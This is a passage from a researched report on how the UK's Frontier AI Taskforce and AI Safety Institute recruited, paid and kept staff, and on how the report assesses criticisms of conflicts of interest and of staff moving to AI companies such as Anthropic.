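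Even one person's experience is hard to count. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he had worked on AI and machine learning for 10 years, two more than Hogarth credited him with in the same year. A difference of two years for each of 23 people would add 46 years to the total, more than twice the growth that Hogarth reported between November and January.

The total also leaves out how much time each person gave. A professor who split the week between Oxford and the Taskforce might add as many years as someone who worked there full-time, and Hogarth did not say whether he adjusted for this. A biologist or hacker who was new to AI would add little to the total, although a team that tests whether models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks needs both kinds of expert.

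Hogarth's claim in October to have "tripled the capacity" of the research team appears to rest on this measure, since 150 is three times 50. It does not mean the team had three times as many people or could test three times as many models. Growth then slowed sharply, with the total rising by only 18 years from November to January, while the institute was reorganising its team and arranging the departures of Krueger and Chowdhury. The slowdown may be one reason Hogarth stopped publishing the total, although by May he also had finished products to report, including published test results and free software for running evaluations.

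### How large did the staff become?

Headcount is a simpler measure, but it depends on which staff are counted. From the start, ministers planned for the researchers to work beside a separate team of civil servants, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). That November, the Taskforce became a more specialised institute, with the research team as its core. The Taskforce's work on public services and on Britain's wider AI capability stayed elsewhere in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

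Researchers remained a small part of the government's AI workforce. Munby told MPs in December 2023 that about 120 people worked in the department's dedicated AI teams. In February 2024 the minister Saqib Bhatti (2024) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Policy Directorate and the institute together had roughly 200 officials. If this figure included the institute's 23 technical researchers, they made up about one in nine of those officials.

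It is unclear whether the institute reached its target of 50 to 60 people by the end of 2024. Hogarth gave the target in the same sentence as the figure of 23 technical researchers, so he seems to have meant technical staff alone. *Our First Year*, the November 2024 progress review by the institute's two leaders, Ilott and Leung, contains no headcount.

The earlier figures suggest that the target would have been difficult to meet. Between early February and late May 2024, the team grew from 23 to just over 30, or by about two people a month. At that rate it would have had about 45 technical staff at the end of the year, slightly short of the target. But two changes could each have sped up hiring enough to make up the difference. In May the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to attract people there. That year it also asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil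 service hiring, for help in recruiting specialists faster, as the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes.

By 2026 the institute had clearly passed the target, but accounts of its size differ. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its staff at roughly 100. In June, the Civil Service's job advert *Director AISI* gave a total of about 200, including more than 100 technical staff. The newspaper may have used the technical figure for the whole institute. The advert is probably more reliable on the total, because it described the organisation the new director would help to lead.

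If so, the technical team was more than four times as large as in February 2024, and the other half of the staff worked in areas such as policy, operations and national security. The Star found weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers among them. The Taskforce first looked for people who understood frontier models, but three years later its successor also employed many specialists in the dangers those models might create.

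## How did the civil service hire and keep people whom companies could pay more?

The researchers who joined the Taskforce became civil servants, so DSIT had to follow the law on civil service hiring. Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select people "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, writes the detailed rules and audits how departments apply them.

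When Hogarth began hiring, the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* required departments to appoint on merit after a fair and open competition. A department had to advertise the job publicly, let anyone apply, and assess candidates without bias against published criteria. A panel of at least two people ranked the suitable candidates, and the department had to offer the job to whoever came first. If it wanted to pay over 20 per cent more than the advertised salary, it needed the Commission's approval, because advertising the higher figure might have drawn better applicants.

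The principle goes back to the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, which set out to stop ministers and officials giving government jobs to their friends. But the principle is awkward for an employer that wants one particular person. To hire Geoffrey Irving under the ordinary rule, DSIT would have had to advertise a post, hope that he applied, and appoint someone else if that person ranked higher. It also could not easily have raised its offer if a company made him a better one.

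### Lawful ways round the competition

Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission waive the competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. This permission is called an exception. The Commission recognises ten kinds, and three of them suited a new AI unit:

- **Temporary appointments (Exception 1)**, when the need is so urgent or the job so short that a full competition would be impractical or disproportionate
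- **Secondments (Exception 3)**, when an outside employer lends someone to the government
- **Highly specialist skills (Exception 4)**, when the civil service lacks a skill and an open competition is unlikely to find suitable people in time

Each exception normally lasts up to two years. Departments can approve most exceptions themselves, and the Commission audits a sample afterwards. But they need its approval in advance for a term of more than two years, or for a second exception for the same person within 12 months. They also need it for jobs at or above Pay Band 2 of the Senior Civil Service, usually a director's grade, and for any other job with a salary that high. A well-paid engineer who manages no staff could therefore need the same approval as a director. The salary threshold was £88,000 in March 2018 and had risen to £97,000 by the time Kate Owen, then the Commission's interim chief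 executive, wrote *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*.

Exceptions made up 6,977 of the 98,328 government appointments in 2023–24, or about 7 per cent, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024). One of the review's examples is a systems engineer who knew how to run untrusted computer code safely. The unnamed department had been unable to fill the job because it could not match industry salaries.

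### How the first recruits came in

The Taskforce hired its first researchers under these general rules, before the Commission made any special arrangement for it. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment, so Exception 3 covered them. It is not clear which route DSIT used for each of the others. Exceptions 1 and 4 would both have suited a unit that needed researchers before a summit in November, but DSIT would have had to make a separate case to the Commission for anyone with a salary above the threshold.

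The Taskforce advertised some jobs publicly from the start. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported in autumn 2023 that the Taskforce had advertised on LinkedIn for a senior research engineer and a senior software engineer. The early team probably included both people whom Hogarth and his colleagues had sought out and people who had answered advertisements.

Exceptions remained common the following summer. In its *Response* (2024) of 30 August to a freedom of information request, DSIT wrote that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute. A second *Response* (2024), of 12 September, listed 15 people DSIT had appointed by exception between 4 July and 19 August. Five were technical staff at the institute. One of the five was a Grade 7, two grades below the Senior Civil Service, and the other four were a grade lower. DSIT could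 approve such appointments itself if the salaries were below the threshold.

### Class approvals

The institute's more expensive recruits were harder to hire quickly, because each one needed the Civil Service Commission's approval. In 2024 the institute asked the Commission for help. The Commission later said that the people the institute wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their fields and were used to starting work about a week after applying, though that may be true only of the fastest companies. An ordinary civil service competition could not come close to that speed, because it takes time to advertise a job, sift the applications, interview a shortlist and rank the candidates.

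In its business case, DSIT argued that the team had to be set up and working quickly to meet an urgent government goal, and that it needed specialised AI skills the department could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission accepted the case and tried out what it called "class approvals", which let a department make several exceptions of one kind before it knows whom it will appoint.

Suppose the institute wanted to hire five research engineers at salaries above the threshold. Under the older procedure, it had to find each engineer, write a case for that person and wait for the Commission's decision before making a firm offer. With a class approval, the Commission agreed to the number and type of jobs in advance, so the institute could interview someone, make an offer and report the appointment afterwards.

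In return, the Civil Service Commission limited the kinds of role and how the institute filled them. Candidates had to go through several interviews, some technical and some about how they behaved at work. The Commission began with a small number of appointments, monitored them and required regular reports. It also publishes details of exceptions at Pay Band 2 and above. Once it was satisfied with the pilot, it allowed the institute more appointments and offered the same arrangement to other organisations. Its annual report lists ten class approvals across government in 2024–25, including one for Australians joining Britain's nuclear submarine programme.

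Class approvals did not remove every delay, because recruits still needed security vetting and had to meet nationality rules. Civil service jobs are broadly open only to British, Irish, Commonwealth and some other European and Turkish nationals. This excludes Americans, who include many of the best-known AI researchers. When the institute advertised for a new research chief in June 2026 (*Chief Research Officer*), it offered candidates who did not meet the nationality rules "an alternative appointment route", but warned that this could take longer. The institute has still employed Americans, including Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards.

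### Fifteen appointments in 2025

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* shows how the institute used the arrangement. It lists appointments reported between April and September 2025 under class approvals and under "bulk" approvals, which are for a group of people the department has already named. Fifteen of the 33 entries are for the institute. Nine are dated within that period, and the other six are dated 24 October, after the period given in the table's title.

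| Kind of role | April to September | 24 October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of testing and alignment, and a research lead | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Research scientists, research engineers and a data scientist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Software engineers and their managers | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Technical engagement, programme management and information security | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **9** | **6** | **15** |

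All 15 appointments were temporary, made under Exception 1 for 24 months at Pay Band 2. According to a footnote, the pay band can refer to a person's salary, grade or both, so the software engineers were probably paid like directors without holding a director's rank.

The institute probably hired more people than this by exception. The table leaves out anyone below Pay Band 2 and anyone whose name the Commission withheld for confidentiality. People who won an open competition would not appear in it.

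The institute was the only organisation in the table to use this kind of approval to hire people directly. The other 18 entries were all secondments. Twelve were lawyers on loan to the Competition and Markets Authority, mostly for five to eight months, and four were academics at the Foreign Office.

### Did exceptions weaken open competition?

An employer that can hire without a full competition may favour people it already knows. AI safety is a small field where many senior researchers have worked together, and someone who doesn't know them might never hear about a job. The institute could tell from interviews whether a candidate was good enough, but not whether a full competition would have attracted someone better.

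Exceptions became politically sensitive in the summer of 2024, amid complaints that the new Labour government was using them to bring its supporters into the civil service. The Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had approved for themselves that July and August. It was largely satisfied, but found that some departments had made appointments for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner. It concluded that, ideally, such appointments should be short and departments should fill the jobs through a full competition as soon as possible.

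All 15 of the institute's appointments in the 2025 table were for the full two years. These appointments did not break the rules, because the Commission had approved the arrangement. But the Commission had routinely accepted at the institute a practice it had criticised in other departments.

The use of Exception 1 is also a little odd, because DSIT's case relied heavily on scarce skills, which are the grounds for Exception 4. Exception 1 is for urgent or short-lived needs, and the Commission noted in a review that it does not require any special skill. By 2025 the institute was more than a year old, and its need for a software engineering manager or a chief information security officer was unlikely to end within two years. Departments may be more used to Exception 1. Of the 461 requests for exceptions that the Commission considered in 2024–25, 180 were for temporary appointments and only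 five for highly specialist skills.

Owen had defended exceptions by saying that the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in some fields, such as AI. A department must justify not holding a competition and show that it cannot find the skills among its own staff. The people it appoints must follow the same code of conduct as other civil servants, including the duty to be impartial. Writing later about the institute, Owen said the Commission had helped "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles flexibly.

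The Commission seldom refuses a request. It turned down eight of the 461 in 2024–25 and approved another 32 only in part. Departments may be bringing it only strong cases, or it may be too lenient.

Her defence is convincing for 2023 and 2024, when the unit had to build a team in months and would probably have lost candidates during a long competition. It is weaker for an established employer that can plan its hiring a year ahead. In 2026 the institute held an open competition for its chief research officer, even though this was one of the hardest posts to fill. Publishing the names still gives outsiders some protection against favouritism, since anyone can look up who got the jobs and ask why.

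### What the institute could pay

Faster hiring did not solve the problem of money. By 2026 the institute paid its technical staff very well by civil service standards.

| Post | Date | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy director for talent and operations | March 2026 | £81,000 to £117,800 |
| Staff other than senior leaders | May 2026 | Up to £145,000 |
| Chief research officer | June 2026 | £230,000 to £240,000 |

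AISI's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* advertised for a manager to run the institute's recruitment, finance and security, who could earn less than a senior researcher. The post of director general, overseeing the whole institute, came with a salary of £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. The chief research officer would earn at least £56,000 more than that. The government was clearly willing to depart from its usual pay hierarchy to get researchers.

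The pay was still far below what companies offered. The Star reported that many of the institute's staff had given up packages worth millions of dollars. The top salary for most staff was £145,000 (about $195,000), which is about a tenth of a $2 million package.

Company pay often includes shares, which makes the gap harder to measure and sometimes far larger. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. Someone who turned down $100,000 of its shares at the earlier price would have missed out on about $22 million, minus the dilution from later share issues. Few people could have foreseen that in 2023, but by 2026 recruits with offers from leading AI companies knew it could happen.

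The government's best financial benefit was its pension. DSIT paid in an extra 28.97 per cent of salary, which came to £66,631 a year for a chief research officer on £230,000. This was generous, but unlikely to change the mind of someone choosing between a job at the institute and one at a company that offered shares.

### "We can compete on mission"

In its October 2023 progress report, quoted by Computer Weekly, the Taskforce wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier AI. The Taskforce acknowledged that the leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. Part of its answer was to help DSIT and the University of Bristol launch Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that would let Taskforce researchers take on larger projects.

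Location was another obstacle, because many of the people the institute wanted lived around San Francisco. In May 2024 it announced that it would open an office there, its first abroad. AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* listed hiring "more top talent" as the first reason, followed by working closely with the American AI Safety Institute. According to TechRadar's *UK AI Safety Institute to open new US office*, the office was due to open that summer with a small technical team under a research director. It is unclear how many people the office helped the institute recruit.

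Irving gave the fullest account of why a senior researcher would accept the pay cut. In "Why I joined AISI", he wrote that AI safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. He thought many safety methods could work given enough time, but competition put companies under constant pressure to choose speed over caution. He told TIME that even companies that wanted to put safety first "are not in a position where that's easy to do". He thought governments could help coordinate a safer course, but to do so they needed to understand the risks.

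He also thought he would make more of a difference in government. Safety work was short of people everywhere, but senior researchers willing to work close to policy were especially scarce. He asked many people for advice, and all but one told him to choose the institute.

Irving's third reason was that he found it "a personal relief" to move to an organisation that worked only on safety. Safety research inside an AI company can also speed up the development of more powerful systems. Irving believed the benefits often outweighed this risk, but he found that argument uncomfortable to live with day to day.

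The institute could also offer unusual freedom. Before he joined, Irving asked what he would work on, since other people were already running the evaluations. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with ideas. Younger recruits could get responsibility early. After Harvard, Davies chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, and at 25 he was leading a team that attacked the largest AI companies' newest models.

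These accounts come from people who took the jobs. The institute published Irving's post, which ends with an invitation to join, partly to attract applicants. People who looked at the salary and stayed at Google DeepMind or OpenAI have had less reason to write about it, so it is hard to tell how often the institute's recruiting succeeded.

### Who stayed and who left

Fixed terms also made it harder for the institute to keep people. Someone hired for two years under an exception could stay longer only if the Commission approved an extension or they won a permanent job in open competition. The Commission's rules let departments make some temporary staff permanent without a competition, but only in junior grades.

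The Commission usually agrees to extensions. In 2024–25 departments made 49 requests to extend appointments at Pay Band 2 or an equivalent salary, and the Commission approved 41 in full and six in part, and refused two. The limit was therefore probably less of a barrier than it looks, but managers had to make the case again and staff were left unsure of their future.

A short term suited some recruits. In the New York Times article that The Star republished, some called their time at the institute a "tour of duty". It is easier to give up a company salary for two years than for a career. Even the advertisement for the chief research officer gave an expected minimum stay of only one year, which was not binding.

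The institute does not appear to publish a turnover rate. Its advertisements gave a staff of about 250 in March 2026 and about 200 in June, but the difference more likely comes from how the institute counted than from 50 departures in three months. The technical team had grown so much by then that the institute must have been hiring people much faster than it lost them.

Some important staff left. Nitarshan Rajkumar, DSIT's original frontier researcher, left in August 2024. Tom Reed, who had worked mostly on testing models before release, went to the think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. The biggest known loss came in 2026, when Irving and members of the institute's alignment team left to start a non-profit.

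In May 2026, Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the institute for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He called it his favourite job to date and wrote that his reasons for joining still held. He did not mention pay or blame bureaucracy for his departure. He thought bureaucracy had eased in many ways, because each success had persuaded people in government to give the institute more freedom.

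When he left Google DeepMind, he assumed he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he cared about needed a company's models and computing power. After two years at the institute, he thought he had been wrong, because companies concentrated on a fairly narrow set of approaches and independent researchers could try others.

His new organisation was built on that idea. In June, Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, reported in his newsletter, *Import AI 461*, that researchers from the institute's alignment team had formed a non-profit called Sequent with Timaeus, a start-up working on alignment theory. The non-profit is now called Resolution, and Irving is its chief scientist.

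A higher salary might not have kept Irving, since he wanted to live in California and run a different kind of research. The institute's San Francisco office, if it was still open, evidently didn't keep him either. His departure also suggests that people who come for the mission may leave when they think they can pursue it better elsewhere. By 2026 they could do that at independent organisations as well as at AI companies. Irving stayed on as an adviser to the institute and used his farewell post to urge experienced researchers to apply for his job.

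## Were the recruits too close to AI companies or to one school of thought?

Critics have made three charges against the people behind the Taskforce and the institute. In the autumn of 2023, critics said that some of them had financial ties to companies whose models the unit would test, and that many shared an outlook that put possible catastrophes ahead of harms AI was already causing. The third charge came later, as people who had worked on AI in government took jobs with the companies, especially Anthropic.

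### Ties to the companies

The Citizens gathered most of the early evidence. It published its findings itself and in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, so the two accounts are not independent. Apart from Hogarth, they focused on Matt Clifford, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who sat on the advisory board, and David Krueger, who was one of the first researchers.

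Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, had the most direct link. He was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, which he had co-founded and which helps people start technology companies and invests in them. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017 and again in 2022. Clifford therefore had a business relationship with Hassabis, who ran a company whose models the Taskforce hoped to test, though the investments gave him no stake in DeepMind.

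Bengio had looser ties to AI companies. Google had given $10 million in three grants since 2016 to Mila, the Montréal institute he directed. He had also co-founded a start-up, Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020. According to The Citizens, ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to key employees, including Bengio, who stayed on as an adviser. ServiceNow worked with several British government departments, but it was not one of the three developers that had promised the Taskforce access to their models.

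Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021. If he still held a stake in it, he had a financial interest in one of those three developers. The Citizens asked DSIT about this and got no reply. Christiano had also co-founded the Alignment Research Center, one of the Taskforce's partners, so he was advising a unit that worked with his own organisation.

These links deserved an explanation, but all three men were advisers and did not run the tests. The Citizens obscured this by calling Christiano "an integral part" of the Taskforce. It also wrongly said that the companies would receive early access to models, when they had promised that access to the government.

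Hogarth sold most of his shares in AI companies, but the investigation's best question was about everyone else. The Taskforce had promised that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but DSIT did not respond when Byline Times asked what this meant in practice. The question matters more for staff such as Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, who came straight from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, than for the board. Civil servants have to declare relevant interests to their department, but the public rarely sees what those below the top grades declare. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing whether a tester owns shares in a company they are testing.

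### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them believe that one of the best causes is preventing human extinction, including extinction caused by AI, and the movement's wealthy supporters have paid for much of the research on that risk.

In autumn 2023, Politico published a story about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI plans, and both The Citizens and Byline Times referred readers to it. The Citizens argued that the movement and the big technology companies together explained why the coming summit would focus on distant disasters and leave out "grave immediate harms". It thought the companies benefited because fear of future systems drew attention away from what they were already doing and could help them shut out new competitors.

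The evidence was most specific for Krueger. The Citizens listed five grants to him from funders linked to the movement, totalling $2.34 million. The largest was $1 million from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main grantmaker. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the money, but grants of this size usually pay for an academic's students and equipment. He had also helped Mila get a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant and worked as a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with roots in the movement.

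In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano worked. He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens cited Open Philanthropy's own page about the grant, which disclosed these relationships. This was a conflict of interest for Open Philanthropy to manage, but it was six years old and had nothing to do with the British government. Christiano also sat on the board of Ought, a research organisation that had received $5 million from the fund of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency exchange. This third link was weaker still, since it had no bearing on how he would judge an AI model.

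Krueger and Christiano had ties to effective altruism through funding, work and friendship. But the recruits seem not to have turned the government towards catastrophic risk, because Sunak had announced the summit and redirected the £100 million to safety by 12 June 2023, before Hogarth had recruited anyone. Clifford was already advising on the Taskforce by then, but The Citizens did not link him to effective altruism.

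The government more likely chose its subject first and then hired from the field that studied it. Effective altruists had done a lot to build that field, and some of the Taskforce's first researchers had worked at AI safety non-profits.

The charge about outlook is also hard to reconcile with the charge about money. People who fear extinction often want AI companies to slow down, as Hogarth did in his *Financial Times* essay. The Citizens could answer that such people helped the companies unintentionally, for example by supporting safety rules that only the richest developers could afford to follow. That is possible, but showing it would require evidence about the effects of particular rules, which a list of someone's grants doesn't provide.

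### The stronger objection

A more serious criticism applies regardless of anyone's grants or friendships. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers who study AI's effects on society had been arguing since before the Taskforce existed that talk of superhuman systems distracts people from discrimination, the exploitation of workers and the growing power of a few companies. Their main question is who decides which risks to measure.

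Suppose an employer uses a model to sort job applications, and it ranks women below equally qualified men. The women lose out now, and may never find out why. A test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon will not reveal this discrimination. If the government employs many people to test for weapons and few to test for discrimination, ministers will get far more evidence about weapons. Discrimination may then seem less important partly because few people have measured it. A team of people with similar careers is less likely to notice this gap in the evidence.

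Harm to workers and excessive market power are even harder to find by testing a model, because they depend on who owns and uses the technology. Workers may suffer when an employer uses AI to monitor or replace them, and customers may suffer when a handful of companies own the best models and the computers that run them. A team that needs those companies' permission to test their models is also badly placed to tell ministers that the companies have too much power.

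Clifford argued that present harms were part of AI safety. He told MPs at a hearing that unacceptable bias in an AI system was "a safety risk", and put misinformation and election interference in the same category. He said that AI had not created most of these risks, but that more capable models might make them different in kind as well as larger.

Some of the hiring supports him. Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Rumman Chowdhury joined in 2023 to work on AI's effects on society. Chowdhury soon left, so Chris Summerfield is better evidence. He became research director for societal impacts and stayed at the institute. But this work depended on what ministers wanted. After they excluded bias from the institute's remit in February 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Fortune (2025) that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with such harms.

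The advisory board's membership is a weaker defence. Most members came from outside AI research, so the board could hardly be called a group of effective altruists. Some were national security officials, who would want to know about weapons and cyberattacks whatever they thought of effective altruism, which suggests another reason for the Taskforce's priorities. But nobody on the board was known mainly for work on discrimination, employment or competition, so it did not include the critics' point of view.

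The Taskforce's supporters can also point out that few people outside the companies had studied how to test models for dangerous abilities. If the Taskforce had turned away everyone with effective altruist funding, it would have lost much of a very small field. This shortage is a good reason for hiring Krueger and consulting Christiano, but it does not explain why the Taskforce recruited so few specialists in discrimination. Fairness in machine learning was by then an established subject with researchers in many universities. Hogarth and ministers had other priorities, as Hogarth openly said.

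### From government to Anthropic

By September 2026, at least five people who had held senior posts in or around government had joined Anthropic. None of those posts was at the institute, but Sunak had created it and Clifford had helped design it.

| Person | Public role | Job at Anthropic | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy McGregor | DSIT deputy director for international AI policy | External affairs, March 2025 | No contact with government for three months; limited lobbying ban for one year |
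| Liam Booth-Smith | Sunak's chief of staff | External affairs, 2025 | No approaches to government to influence its decisions |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime Minister until July 2024 | Senior adviser, 2025 | No lobbying, and no starting contact with government, until July 2026 |
| James Lowe | DSIT head of AI engineering | Technical staff, December 2025 | No use of privileged information |
| Matt Clifford | Chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Managing director of international affairs, September 2026 | Recusal at ARIA until he left it |

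Sunak's post was paid and part-time. He needed advice on it from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted former ministers' jobs. In its letter to him that September, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the post as a reward. Sunak had met Anthropic only as part of a group, at the Downing Street meeting of May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. But the committee noted that his AI policies "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic", and worried that he might give it unfair access to government.

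It therefore set five conditions:

- He must not use or disclose privileged information from his time in office.
- He must not lobby the British government for Anthropic, or use his contacts to help it.
- He must not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts with the British government.
- He must advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid subjects that conflicted with his time as Prime Minister.
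- He must not start any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.

The first condition is permanent. The other four lasted for two years from the day he left office. The committee wrote to him 14 months into that period, so these conditions restricted him for only about ten months, until July 2026. As an MP, he is still under Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying. Sunak told the committee he would give his pay to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had founded. That pledge addresses the suspicion that he took the job for money, but not the concern about influence.

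The restrictions on officials varied. According to DSIT, McGregor started at Anthropic 18 days after leaving the civil service. She could not lobby for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular. After three months, though, she could work with the government on the cooperation agreement it had signed with the company in February 2025, the month she left. Lowe, an engineer, changed employers overnight and had no lobbying ban. ACOBA saw Booth-Smith's job as riskier because it was in external affairs, and warned in its *Advice letter* that if he contacted the government first, people could easily see it as lobbying.

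### Clifford's two jobs

Clifford's case caused the biggest dispute, because he planned to work for Anthropic while also working for ARIA, a public body that funds high-risk scientific research, much of it connected with AI. Officials learned of his plans on 31 July 2026 and agreed safeguards in August. On 2 September he announced the Anthropic job, which involved leading the company's work with governments outside North America.

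Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected two days later. In the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop Clifford passing on commercially valuable information. In an openDemocracy article, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026), Tom Darling pointed out that, as ARIA's chair, Clifford could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Darling also thought that British start-ups would struggle to win government contracts against a company whose executive knew every senior politician and official who mattered.

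In its defence, Anthropic said Clifford would take no part in ARIA business that involved the company. It argued that ARIA's executives, not its chair, made decisions about purchases and about spending on individual programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). ARIA already paid for a licence from Anthropic, but the company said Clifford had played no part in those discussions (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*). Clifford explained his move by saying that people everywhere wanted a say in how AI was built and used, and that Anthropic took this seriously (The Stack, *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*).

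The arrangement lasted five days. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports that Clifford announced on 7 September that he would step down so that his new job did not become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. Onwurah welcomed the decision but still wanted to see how officials had assessed the conflict. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked in its *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy jobs and large technology companies.

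The government asked Clifford to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor, and he agreed. The science minister, Chris McDonald, set stricter terms for those two months, telling Onwurah that ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic and would report to the department every fortnight (McDonald, 2026). He also asked officials to look for ways to handle conflicts better. But he did not answer Onwurah's question about whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford's resignation suggests that his was too serious, at least politically, even though nobody accused him of misusing his position.

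### What the business appointment rules can enforce

The business appointment rules cover jobs that ministers and civil servants take after leaving government. They are meant to prevent people from rewarding favours with jobs, and to stop companies from gaining an unfair advantage through a former official's knowledge or contacts. Clifford's case instead involved a conflict between two posts he held at once, and officials assessed it under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies.

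The government abolished ACOBA in October 2025 and gave its work on former ministers to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026), whose annual report describes the procedure. For two years after leaving office, a former minister must apply before accepting or announcing a job. For most paid jobs, the applicant describes the role and any past dealings with the employer, and the relevant departments check the account and suggest restrictions. The adviser then sends the applicant draft advice, followed by a final letter that is published once the job is public. The usual conditions are a permanent ban on using privileged information and temporary bans on lobbying and on advising about government contracts. Under Cabinet Office's *Business appointment rules for ministers*, former Cabinet ministers are also expected to wait at least three months.

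Under the Cabinet Office's *Business appointment rules for crown servants guidance*, the restrictions last one year for civil servants at Grade 6 or below and two years for deputy directors and directors. A Grade 7 researcher who left the institute in January 2027 would therefore be free of them a year later. The Cabinet Office's *Business appointment rules for crown servants* normally bans the most senior officials from lobbying for two years and allows a waiting period of up to two years. The Civil Service Commission advises on these officials' cases, and departments decide the rest. Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*, reported that the Commission began its first audit of departments' decisions only in April 2026.

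Enforcement is weak. If a former minister ignores the rules, the Independent Adviser can write to them, usually publishing the letter, and tell the Prime Minister. The Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog set up in 2025, reviewed the system in July 2026. *The UK Allows Former Politicians To Break Lobbying Rules With Impunity* (Mortimer, 2026) reported the commission's finding that the rules relied only on the threat to a person's reputation. According to legal advice, the government could not enforce sanctions unless it made breaches a crime. The commission proposed a public register of serious offenders and, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026), also wanted the Cabinet Office to look into penalties.

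The UK government promised financial sanctions when it announced the reforms in *Ethics and Integrity Commission to drive up standards across the public sector*. But the Institute for Government pointed out that ministers could not force a former colleague to repay severance money without a new law.

The rules can delay a former official's lobbying and make the move public, but even someone who follows them fully takes an understanding of the government's thinking to the new job. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued after Clifford's move that this knowledge could weaken the government's position when it later wanted to urge caution on AI companies.

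### What would count as evidence of bias?

A tester's link to a company is a reason to check for bias, but it does not show that the tester changed a result. To find out, outsiders could repeat the institute's tests on several companies' models. If the institute had regularly missed weaknesses in Anthropic's models while reporting similar ones in a competitor's, it would need to explain the difference. If a tester later joined a company, investigators could compare that tester's last assessments of the company's models with those of colleagues who stayed. Both checks would require detailed results and the names of the people who ran each test.

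The Citizens and Byline Times identified no result that anyone had altered or suppressed, and Onwurah and Byrne did not allege one in their letters about Clifford. DSIT (2026) listed no senior leaver who joined a leading AI developer between January and March 2026, but DSIT publishes job moves only for senior grades and their equivalents, so a junior researcher who left the institute for OpenAI would not appear.

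The charge that the recruits were too close to one school of thought is stronger, because the unit did put catastrophic and national security risks first. But Sunak and the security officials wanted the same thing, so these priorities do not show that the recruits imposed their own views. Whether the priorities were biased depends on how likely the catastrophes are and whether other parts of government were dealing with the harms that the institute left out.

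Even if none of its recruits had ties to AI companies, the institute would have a reason to be lenient, because companies can refuse to submit their models for testing. A week after Clifford announced his move, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model.

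## What could the team test by the time of the Bletchley summit?

By the time the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, the Taskforce could run simple tests on AI models that companies had already released. It did not yet have a regular process for testing new models before release, and outside organisations had done much of the work it showed to delegates.

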